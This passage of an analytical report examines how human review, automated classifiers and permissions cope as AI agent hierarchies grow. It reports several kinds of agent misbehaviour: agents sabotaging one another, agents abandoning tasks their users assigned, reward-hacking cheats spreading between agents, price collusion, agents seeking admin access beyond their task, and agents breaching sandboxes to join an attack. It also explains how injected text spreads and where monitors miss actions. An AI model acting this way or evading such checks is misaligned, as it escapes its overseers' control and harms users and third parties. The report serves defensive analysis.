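| 100 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
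| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.012 |

The real limits are lower because requests arrive at random. If ρ is the share of the person's time spent on decisions, and each decision takes one minute, a request waits about ρ/(2(1 − ρ)) minutes on average before the person gets to it. The wait is 2 minutes with 16 agents (ρ = 0.8) and 9.5 minutes with 19 agents (ρ = 0.95).

The formula also assumes that agents escalate the right decisions. An agent that never escalates takes up no one's time, but it also gets no oversight. A low escalation rate is therefore desirable only if agents still escalate the dangerous actions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes supervising many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, where someone has to work out which agents deserve scrutiny.

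Agent review can already greatly reduce the number of permission requests that reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person, requiring 12 hours of decisions at one minute each. When a second agent reviewed them, three reached a person.

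If we assume, here and below, that an agent takes 100 actions an hour, those figures mean 7.2 escalations an hour in manual mode and 0.03 with automated review. One person could then handle the escalations from eight agents in manual mode, or from 2,000 with automated review.

But agents also stop for reasons other than permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified why Claude Code stopped on its own. Only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were because Claude lacked a password or some other form of access. In 35%, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and an automated reviewer can't tell it which one the user prefers.

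### How well people supervise

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether users check what they approve, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

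Testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A person with 20 agents and 60 escalations an hour, as in the calculation above, would pass 50 prompts within the first hour, and so probably couldn't do the job well even with enough time for it.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers with real data at risk may be more careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change. Still, other evidence supports it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

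*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a problem it calls "oversight saturation", in which reviewers come to trust the output too much, repeated requests wear them down, and they may eventually lose the skills that review requires. This can happen long before a failure makes it visible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that an approver has to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done. An approver who oversees several agents has to recall a different goal, plan and history each time they switch between them.

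Experienced users approve fewer individual actions. In the February study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people interrupted in time. In data from Anthropic's developer service, human involvement of any kind fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

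#### Several agents at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel coding agents at Microsoft. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. Each person's maximum was generally between three and eight, though one described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 found coordination and monitoring a burden. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer they hadn't known it needed.

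The researchers then built a dashboard that planned the work, logged each session and flagged agents that needed attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel work, spent 20 minutes each on two small projects, one with the dashboard and one without. The dashboard raised the average peak number of parallel agents from 2.3 to 3.3 and the average number of completed tickets from 4.2 to 5.7 out of six. It did not significantly improve how much control developers felt they had or how well they thought they could redirect an agent. Neither version of the task required code review, so the study measured how many agents a person can keep busy more than how many they can check.

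One person cannot read everything that many agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read. With 20 agents writing continuously, the supervisor could read less than 1% of the output.

#### Robots, drones and driverless cars

In research on robot teams, fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives it as (NT + IT)/IT, where NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the person needs to attend to it. An agent that works for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 20, the same result as the escalation arithmetic.

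Measured values are lower. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes Olsen and Wood's simulated search tasks, in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, though that number probably depends on the task. Other work puts the range at eight to twelve.

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones. They kept track of 5 to 10 drones, but with more than that they stopped following the fleet and reacted to alerts. The sample is small, but the pilots were professionals using a display built for the purpose, so ordinary users might well manage fewer. *GURU* (2026) notes that US civil rules let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

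Much higher ratios are possible when people don't monitor continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or 43 cars for each assistant. The assistants answer a car's requests for information, and the car can reject their advice. At 400,000 rides a week, this staffing allows at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time per ride. The post doesn't give the number of requests, although Senator Markey's office asked seven operators that month how often humans intervene.

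Waymo's arrangement works only if the car recognises that it needs help and can stay safe until the answer comes. A coding agent that pauses to ask is usually harmless while it waits. An agent that doesn't know it should ask is dangerous, because someone has to notice the problem in time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies the time available to intervene as one of the strongest predictors of whether a supervisor takes over successfully, often more important than experience. Wider hierarchies reduce that time because the same work finishes sooner.

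### What depth hides

A main agent normally reads only a subagent's report, so it can't tell a well-supported conclusion from an invented one unless the report shows where the conclusion came from. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the subagents in its research system to cite a source for every important conclusion, so the main agent can check each one.

With more layers, the user sees an even smaller share of the work. Anthropic explains that in an interactive Claude Code session, only the top-level subagent's report comes back to the user, however many agents worked beneath it.

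Instructions can drift as agents pass them down, even when every brief looks reasonable. In the audit described earlier, the programmer might ask for a list of handlers that leak data and add that nothing should change. The main agent tells a subagent to audit ten handlers and confirm any flaws, but leaves out the ban on changes. The subagent then tells a verifier to prove that one flaw is real, and the verifier creates a fake account in the live database to do so, although none of the agents disobeyed its brief.

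The verifier also can't easily ask the user questions, because Claude Code removes the tool for doing so from all subagents except forks. Permission requests still appear in the main session, but a subagent that is unsure what the user meant has to guess, message another agent or mention the doubt in its report. A deep hierarchy may therefore escalate few questions because its agents can't ask the user, rather than because they have few doubts.

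Agents can also fail to share important facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. With most of the models tested, groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, while groups using the best model did so in about 85%. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. The four agents were peers, but an orchestrator faces the same risk whenever only one subagent knows the decisive fact.

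### Control loss in companies

Economists have studied the same problem in companies. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson argued that companies can't grow forever because managers lose some control at every layer. His model uses the span of control, the number of subordinates who report directly to one manager.

Let s be the span and α the share of a manager's intentions that survives each step down. With d layers below the top, the bottom layer has s^d workers, but they do only as much useful work as (αs)^d perfectly directed ones. Adding layers increases output if αs > 1. But each added layer leaves workers doing less of what the top manager intended, and eventually another layer costs more than the extra output is worth.

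A simplified version shows how this could work for agents. Suppose each agent starts five others (s = 5), each layer preserves 90% of the intent (α = 0.9), and only the bottom layer does productive work. Suppose also that each subagent costs $1 and a perfectly directed agent produces $2 worth of work.

| Layers | Agents in bottom layer | Value of their work | Cost of all subagents | Net gain |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
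| 1 | 5 | $9 | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | 25 | $41 | $30 | $11 |
| 3 | 125 | $182 | $155 | $27 |
| 4 | 625 | $820 | $780 | $40 |
| 5 | 3,125 | $3,691 | $3,905 | −$214 |

Four layers is best here. The best depth falls to one layer if 80% of the intent survives each layer, and rises to eight if 95% does. The best depth therefore depends heavily on this percentage, which no one seems to have measured for AI agents.

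A wider span reduces the number of layers, but managers can't widen their spans indefinitely. The management writer Lyndall Urwick advised a limit of five or six subordinates when their work interlocks. Interlocking work matters for agents too, since agents checking files independently are much easier to coordinate than agents working on a redesign together.

The comparison with companies is imperfect, partly because a harness can record every step its agents take, while a company has no complete record of what its employees did. Claude Code stores subagents' transcripts for 30 days by default. Information left out of a report can still be found in the transcripts, and a company can recover some of the lost control by paying for another agent to read them.

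Employees also differ from one another, so their misunderstandings partly average out, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the same name for their code branches. A badly worded brief could therefore mislead a whole layer of such agents at once, which α doesn't capture because it describes a steady average loss.

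Companies also differ from agent hierarchies in motives and speed. Companies lose some control because employees pursue their own interests, which pay and promotion can redirect. A subagent normally exists for one task and has no career to advance. A company also works at human speed, so a director can correct a misunderstanding after next week's meeting, but a hierarchy of agents may have finished the work by then.

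### Automated review

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode by default, unless the user or the organisation had already chosen another setting. In auto mode, a classifier checks risky actions in place of the user. The classifier is a language model separate from the agent it checks.

In the system that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, agents can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands or starting a subagent, go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons at more length before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A blocked agent looks for a safer method. After three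 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the case goes to a person.

The classifier runs two extra checks on subagents. The first is when an agent delegates, and the classifier can block the assignment. This is the best time to catch drift from the user's request, because once the subagent starts, its parent's brief replaces that request and everything in the brief appears authorised. The second is when the subagent finishes. The classifier reviews its actions and report before delivery, partly in case the subagent picked up malicious instructions while working. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning, but the parent still receives the report.

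OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer agent checks only actions that cross the sandbox boundary and would otherwise have needed a person's approval. The reviewer doesn't give the main agent any new permissions.

The table gives published error rates. "Overeager" actions are those in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Reviewer | What it had to catch | Share missed |
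| :- | :- | :- |
| Human testers | 1,053 dangerous commands | 86% |
| Claude Code classifier | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Claude Code classifier | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Claude Code classifier, early version | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code classifier, early version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Codex reviewer, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |

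These tests differ too much to rank the two companies' reviewers. The 17% comes from the most realistic cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. That mistake is probably easier to make deep in a hierarchy, where consent has to be traced back through several briefs. None of the figures separately measures the checks at the start and end of a subagent's work.

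False alarms are rare, and an agent can usually recover from one without help. The early classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff.

#### Approving plans and watching trees

People can also approve a whole plan. Before a scripted workflow starts, Anthropic's prompt shows the planned phases and lets the user inspect the script. A single approval can cover up to 1,000 agents.

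Users seem to give plans more thought than single commands. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. Some plan rejections must reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger the user spotted. In auto mode, Claude Code asks for approval only before the first workflow, and that approval covers every later one, including scripts Claude hasn't written yet. In manual mode, it asks before each run unless the user has told it to stop asking about a particular saved workflow.

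During a run, Claude Code shows nested subagents as a tree, with a count of the agents below each one. Workflows have a similar view, arranged by phase, where the user can open any agent to see its instructions, recent actions and result. A subagent that finishes successfully disappears from the tree immediately, but its transcript remains available. These displays are useful for finding a stuck agent, but a person can't use them to check all the work. Spending 30 seconds on each of 300 agents would take two and a half hours.

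### Does automated review keep up?

A company can run as many classifiers as it has agents, so the amount of automated review can easily grow with the number of agents. Fatigue also doesn't affect classifiers. In the study of 1,053 testers, the classifier's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

The number of missed actions still grows in proportion to the number of agents. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, and each agent takes 100 actions per hour, the classifier would miss a dangerous action about every 29 hours with 20 agents and about every 35 minutes with 1,000. To miss no more dangerous actions with 1,000 agents than with 20, its miss rate would have to fall from 17% to 0.34%.

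Having a person review the commands that a classifier lets through may add little. In Anthropic's study, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the human testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, their overall catch rate of 13.6% implies that they should have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught six, so the commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people too. Using both reviewers would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed only from 11% to 10.4%.

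A monitoring model and the agent it checks may also make the same errors. The early classifier was a Claude model that checked Claude agents. Hiding the agent's explanations from it removes one source of shared error, but both could still make the same false assumption, such as that a server is only for testing. A reviewer model from another company might share fewer of the agent's errors. Fixed rules avoid the problem where they apply, since an agent without the password to a live database can't delete its contents, whatever its reasoning.

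Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer offers no guarantees and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a dangerous request look harmless, or cause damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

A reviewer that checks one agent at a time will miss some kinds of harm. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and the agents sent it requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each request was harmless on its own, so a person or tool has to monitor totals across the whole hierarchy to catch this kind of failure.

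One way to use limited human attention is to review only the actions that can't be undone. In the February study, only 0.8% of tool calls on Anthropic's developer service appeared irreversible. If each agent took 100 actions per hour and each decision took one minute, one person could review every such action by 75 agents. Reviewing them for 1,000 agents would take about 13 people, all of whom would have to keep reading each request before approving it.

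## How does security risk change as hierarchies grow?

As a hierarchy grows, attackers have more agents to mislead and mistakes have more ways to spread. The three main risks grow for different reasons, so reducing one may not reduce the others.

| Risk | What raises it most | Effect of the other dimensions |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hostile text enters through one agent and reaches others | The number of agents that read outside material, then the connections between them | Depth weakens text on its way up, but a misled agent near the top directs all those below it |
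| Subagents hold broader permissions than their tasks need | Depth, because tasks shrink at each layer while inherited permissions don't | Width multiplies the number of agents that hold the permission |
| Agents copy bad behaviour from one another | Connections | Team size alone had almost no effect in tests |

### Exposure and the number of agents

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or a comment in code. Suppose each agent in a run has a chance p of following such an instruction. If the agents' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n agents follows it is

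1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Agents in the run | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 155 | 1.5% | 14% | 79% |
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the risk for 1,000 agents at the 2% that 20 agents face, p would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.002%.

Here n is the total number of agents in the run, so a workflow of 1,000 agents has the same exposure whether 16 or 256 of them run at a time.

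Whether 0.1% is realistic depends on how often agents encounter an attack and how often the attack works. In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on coding agents, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. None of the 720 attempts worked against recent Claude models in auto mode, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Without auto mode's checks, 0.09% worked. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% worked when Codex's automated reviewer was on and 19.03% worked when the agent had full access. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

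Other tests have found much higher rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tested single agents, reports success rates from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2.

If 5.83% of attacks work and about one agent in 58 meets an attack, p is 0.1%. An attacker who knows which file every agent will read can expose them all, and with 20 agents the formula then gives a 70% chance that at least one follows the instruction. But the formula assumes that each agent's response is independent of the others, which is least plausible when every agent reads the same text.

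### Agents that fail together

The identical branch names described earlier suggest that copies of one model can fail together. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments produced other examples. When a group of agents each had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have talked to each other and coordinated. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by cooperating but can profit from betrayal, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

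Suppose 1,000 copies of a model read the same hostile file, and each has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one is misled is 63%. If either all of them follow the file or none do, that chance falls to 0.1%, but a successful attack misleads all 1,000. The average is one misled agent per run in both cases. A company that ran the hierarchy daily would have at least one misled agent on about two days in three if failures were independent, and 1,000 misled agents about once every three years if they were fully shared.

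Real hierarchies probably fall in between. If the agents work in 20 groups of 50 and each group shares a file, the chance that at least one whole group goes wrong is 2%. The independent formula therefore overestimates how often a run fails and underestimates how severe the failures are.

Using several models would make it less likely that all the agents fail at once. But it would also give an attacker more models to try, which could make the attacker more likely to mislead at least one agent.

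### How hostile text moves between agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. Attacks hidden in documents and other tool results succeeded 43% of the time, and attacks carried by messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. These are the highest rates among three older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current products may be less vulnerable. The results still show that checking only what enters the system from outside can miss attacks that travel between its agents.

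The number of other agents each agent meets helps determine whether hostile text keeps spreading. According to *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a self-copying idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the share of meetings in which an agent passes the idea on. If agents pass it on in 31% of meetings, the threshold is just over three contacts.

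In a fully linked team of nine, each agent has eight contacts, so each misled agent would at first mislead about 2.5 others. In a tree with one orchestrator and eight subagents, hostile text that starts in a subagent stops there 69% of the time, because the orchestrator is the subagent's only contact. If the text misleads the orchestrator, it can reach the other seven subagents.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how much an intermediary limits the spread of ideas between agents. They planted an idea in one of six coding agents, which could message either all the others or just one. Ideas that spread well when agents could message all the others spread much less when they could message only one, mostly because the ideas failed at the second step. In separate chains of up to ten steps, some ideas kept spreading but lost much of their original meaning as agents reworded them. Harmful ideas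 generally spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune.

Hostile text can travel much further when agents keep long-term memories and share files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of personal assistants that had no direct contact but read files the others had written. It counted each newly misled assistant along a chain as a hop. The attack reached a fourth hop in 24% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 76% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger runs with 30 assistants, three of which started with a hostile file, the attack reached 60% to 100% of the group, depending on the model.

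Limited exposure to the message slowed its spread more than resistance to it did. An assistant that read an affected file adopted its message 69% to 100% of the time, but only 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read carried the message. Just over half of the affected assistants did not pass it on, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions. One file caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Checking the most widely read files first would therefore slow an outbreak with little effort.

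These assistants had more ways to spread an attack than ordinary subagents do, because they kept memories between tasks and could send files to an outside server. A subagent normally starts with a fresh context window, so hostile text has to persist in a report or a file to spread. The attack was also expensive to develop. The researchers needed 4,002 trial jobs to find a version that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. But self-copying attacks can arise without a research team designing them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that such attacks emerged during adversarial training of its models, with no effect outside simulated tools.

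#### Up and down the tree

Depth partly protects the main agent from subagents in the lowest layer. If hostile text survives 31% of handoffs, it has about a 3% chance of passing up through three layers. If it survives 69% of them, the lowest adoption rate in the study of shared files, the chance is 33%.

Hostile text moves down a hierarchy more easily than up. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal task direction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in multi-agent systems generally, where subagents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently.

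In the three-layer tree of 155 subagents used earlier, an agent in the first layer has 30 agents below it, one in the second has five, and one in the third has none. Suppose a misled subagent misleads every agent below it. An attack that starts at a random subagent then affects 2.8 subagents on average, including the first, compared with one in a flat team. This average equals the average depth of the subagents, so it grows slowly as layers are added. The worst case grows much faster, since misleading the main agent affects the whole tree.

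False information can do harm even if it contains no instructions. In another of Anthropic's August experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. No one told the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept making about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

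The agent could detect the lies because the sources' reports overlapped. An orchestrator saves tokens by giving each subagent separate files, but without overlap it can't detect contradictions between their reports.

### Permissions that pass down the tree

The harm a misled agent can do depends on its permissions. An agent that can only read code might leave a flaw out of the audit report, while one with a database password might delete customer records. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will mislead the worker, so the company limits how much the worker can give away.

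Many harnesses start subagents with permissions similar to their parents'. As of late November 2026, Claude Code subagents inherit most of the main agent's tools. If the main agent runs in auto mode or in the mode that skips most permission prompts, so do its subagents, even if the user has set a stricter mode for them. As of June, about 25% of interactive sessions started in the prompt-skipping mode.

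Permissions can also spread upwards. If a background subagent asks to run a command and the user approves it for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies that approval to the whole session, including the main agent. The user may have meant to trust only the subagent that asked.

As of late October 2026, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw let subagents delegate down to depth 5 by default, with up to five active children per agent, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Every agent could always fall back on shared login profiles, and no setting could prevent this. A full tree under those defaults would give 3,905 subagents access to the same logins.

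An agent may also seek more permission than it needs even when there is no attacker. In a case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the auto mode classifier blocked the attempt.

#### Agents with contradictory tasks

Broad permissions can also make a simple misunderstanding destructive. In August 2026, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to convert one server program from Python. Each copy had a different target language and didn't know about the other copies. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran it 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

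Each agent soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and stopping each other's programs. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes only after one agent had used force and then undone it.

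Agents that reached a truce could still override what people had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks. Asking a person to resolve the contradiction would have been better.

The three agents had no common parent, but something similar could happen in a hierarchy if two branches receive incompatible instructions for the same files. The risk depends mainly on shared access to the server. If each agent could change only its own copy of the program, they would produce three versions to choose from instead of competing to change the same one.

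#### How much narrower permissions help

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of following a hostile instruction. If all of them can change a live database, there is a 63% chance that at least one misled agent can damage it. If only 20 have that permission, the chance falls to 2%, the same as in a hierarchy of 20 agents that all have it.

But a misled agent without the permission might persuade one that has it. Security researchers call an agent tricked into misusing its legitimate authority a confused deputy. If each of the other 980 agents sends its results to one of the 20 that have the permission, and hostile text survives 31% of those handoffs, the overall chance that at least one of the 20 is misled rises to about 28%. If hostile text survives only 2.8% of handoffs, the chance is about 5%. These calculations assume independent failures, but they show why narrow permissions work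 much better when agents are also careful about messages from one another.

### Bad behaviour that agents copy

An agent can learn to misbehave from another agent's work even if nobody planted an instruction. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The experiments included six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it took part. About 80% of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

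Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Under the rules, agents could not write special code just to satisfy a test and had to report a task they couldn't complete properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could see their teammates' earlier code, which was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This exception may not hold for other models or settings, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

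Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on the first of two problems, but none of the agents cheated on the second.

The difference between 44% and 2% probably doesn't come from contact alone. If a problem makes cheating more likely, each agent working on it is more likely to cheat and also to have neighbours who cheat. The team experiments are better evidence of cause, because they changed only what agents saw.

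Team size alone had almost no effect on cheating. When agents had no earlier work to look at, none of the 155 in teams of seven cheated, and two of the 159 in teams of 256 did. A wide hierarchy whose subagents can't see each other's work should therefore be less vulnerable than a small team with a shared record. In practice, though, subagents can often see each other's work through a shared code repository.

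Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of agents that saw the rejected code then cheated too. One reason may be that the code showed them how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. Removing rejected work from the shared record might help more than labelling it, but Vaid didn't test this.

The timing of the warning also mattered. After an honest teammate warned them against the cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled it, compared with 82% if the record had already labelled it as accepted.

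Cheating carried over to new problems less when a new agent took over. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Short-lived subagents may therefore spread bad behavior less than long-running teammates do.

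An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that agents can form connections their developers did not intend. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The counts cover 7 to 13 July and don't show how many agents would have joined without others' influence. A diagram of which agents started which others would have omitted the links between sandboxes, which were the group's most important feature.

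### Defences and their limits

Paul and Nandy compared four defences in their six-agent system. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Through tool results | Between agents | By redirecting the orchestrator |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Safety instructions only | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering and leaving each agent | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
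| Tools limited by role | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual message patterns | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Combining all four defences worked best, but some of the results are hard to explain. Signatures were surprisingly effective, given that a signature proves which agent sent a message but a misled agent can validly sign hostile text. Oddly, checking the text entering and leaving each agent did nothing to stop attacks between agents. The study reports an overall attack success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, although its rates by category average about 3.2%.

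The test also used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the defences could succeed more often. Even at a 4.6% success rate, a hostile file read by 20 agents would have a 61% chance of misleading at least one of them, if their failures were independent.

#### Narrower permissions for each subagent

In Claude Code, users can list the tools a subagent may use, but they need to account for what each tool allows indirectly. A code-review subagent without editing tools can still change files if it can run shell commands. Users can prevent this by removing shell access or adding a script that checks each command before it runs.

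Permissions are harder to set in advance for a subagent whose task doesn't exist yet. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that a parent agent may choose a subagent's task and context while working, so fixed roles are not enough. The orchestrator has to check whether each requested permission fits the task, and software outside the agents has to enforce its decision. This check may be useless if hostile text has already misled the orchestrator.

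#### Scanning and marking reports

Claude Code scans a subagent's final report before the parent reads it. If part of the report imitates a message from the harness, the scan changes that part so that it reads as ordinary text. The scan also adds a warning to some suspicious reports, such as those that mention settings for skipping permission prompts. Anthropic says the scan doesn't determine whether text is malicious and can't replace limits on what a subagent can access.

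The parent also sees a header stating that instructions and claims of approval in the report carry no authority from the user. This should stop a subagent from gaining permission by claiming that the user agreed. But the main agent may still act on a false finding in the report.

Vaid's results suggest that such labels have a limited effect. Copying fell from 86% to 80% when GPT-4.1 agents were told that the shared record was for information only. A header on a subagent's report serves a different purpose and may work better, but permission checks still have to stop any dangerous action that follows.

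#### Isolation

Claude Code can give a subagent its own copy of the code repository and block commands that would affect the original. This protects the files but doesn't isolate the subagent's network access or passwords. A more strongly isolated setup runs each agent on a separate machine with access only to approved websites.

Blocking messages between agents doesn't necessarily stop them from coordinating. In one of Anthropic's August experiments, agents ran competing businesses in a pricing game. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still colluded by matching one another's prices on a public listings board.

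Isolation can also remove useful cooperation. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that worked alone. With the Mythos Preview model, the connected group found 266 flaws and the isolated agents found 21, though the group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. Within the code that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Both found 12 of the same flaws, while the group found 254 that the isolated agents missed and the isolated agents found 9 that the group missed.

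#### Verifiable delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a signed record of what an agent may do. When a parent starts a subagent, a trusted service checks that the child's permissions don't exceed the parent's and then signs a new credential. Tools check it before they act. In *AgentKernel* (2026), the rule for a chain of agents from A₀ to Aₙ is

permissions(Aₙ) ⊆ ... ⊆ permissions(A₁) ⊆ permissions(A₀),

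where ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to". *AgentKernel* argues that checking signatures is safer than relying only on written access policies, because a mistake in a policy can let too much through.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies the same rule to budgets and time limits. If a parent has $10 left and starts five subagents, their budgets together can't exceed $10. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires every step to be traceable to the authority a person originally granted, which would help investigators find where a deep hierarchy exceeded that authority.

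The rule allows a child agent to have the same permissions as its parent, so every agent in a five-layer tree could have full access without breaking it. To narrow access, someone still has to decide which permissions each task needs.

Credentials also can't control what a parent agent tells its subagent. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) explains that a credential can stop a subagent from opening a customer database, but can't stop the parent from including the same records in the subagent's instructions. The paper presents its own delegation scheme as an untested design.

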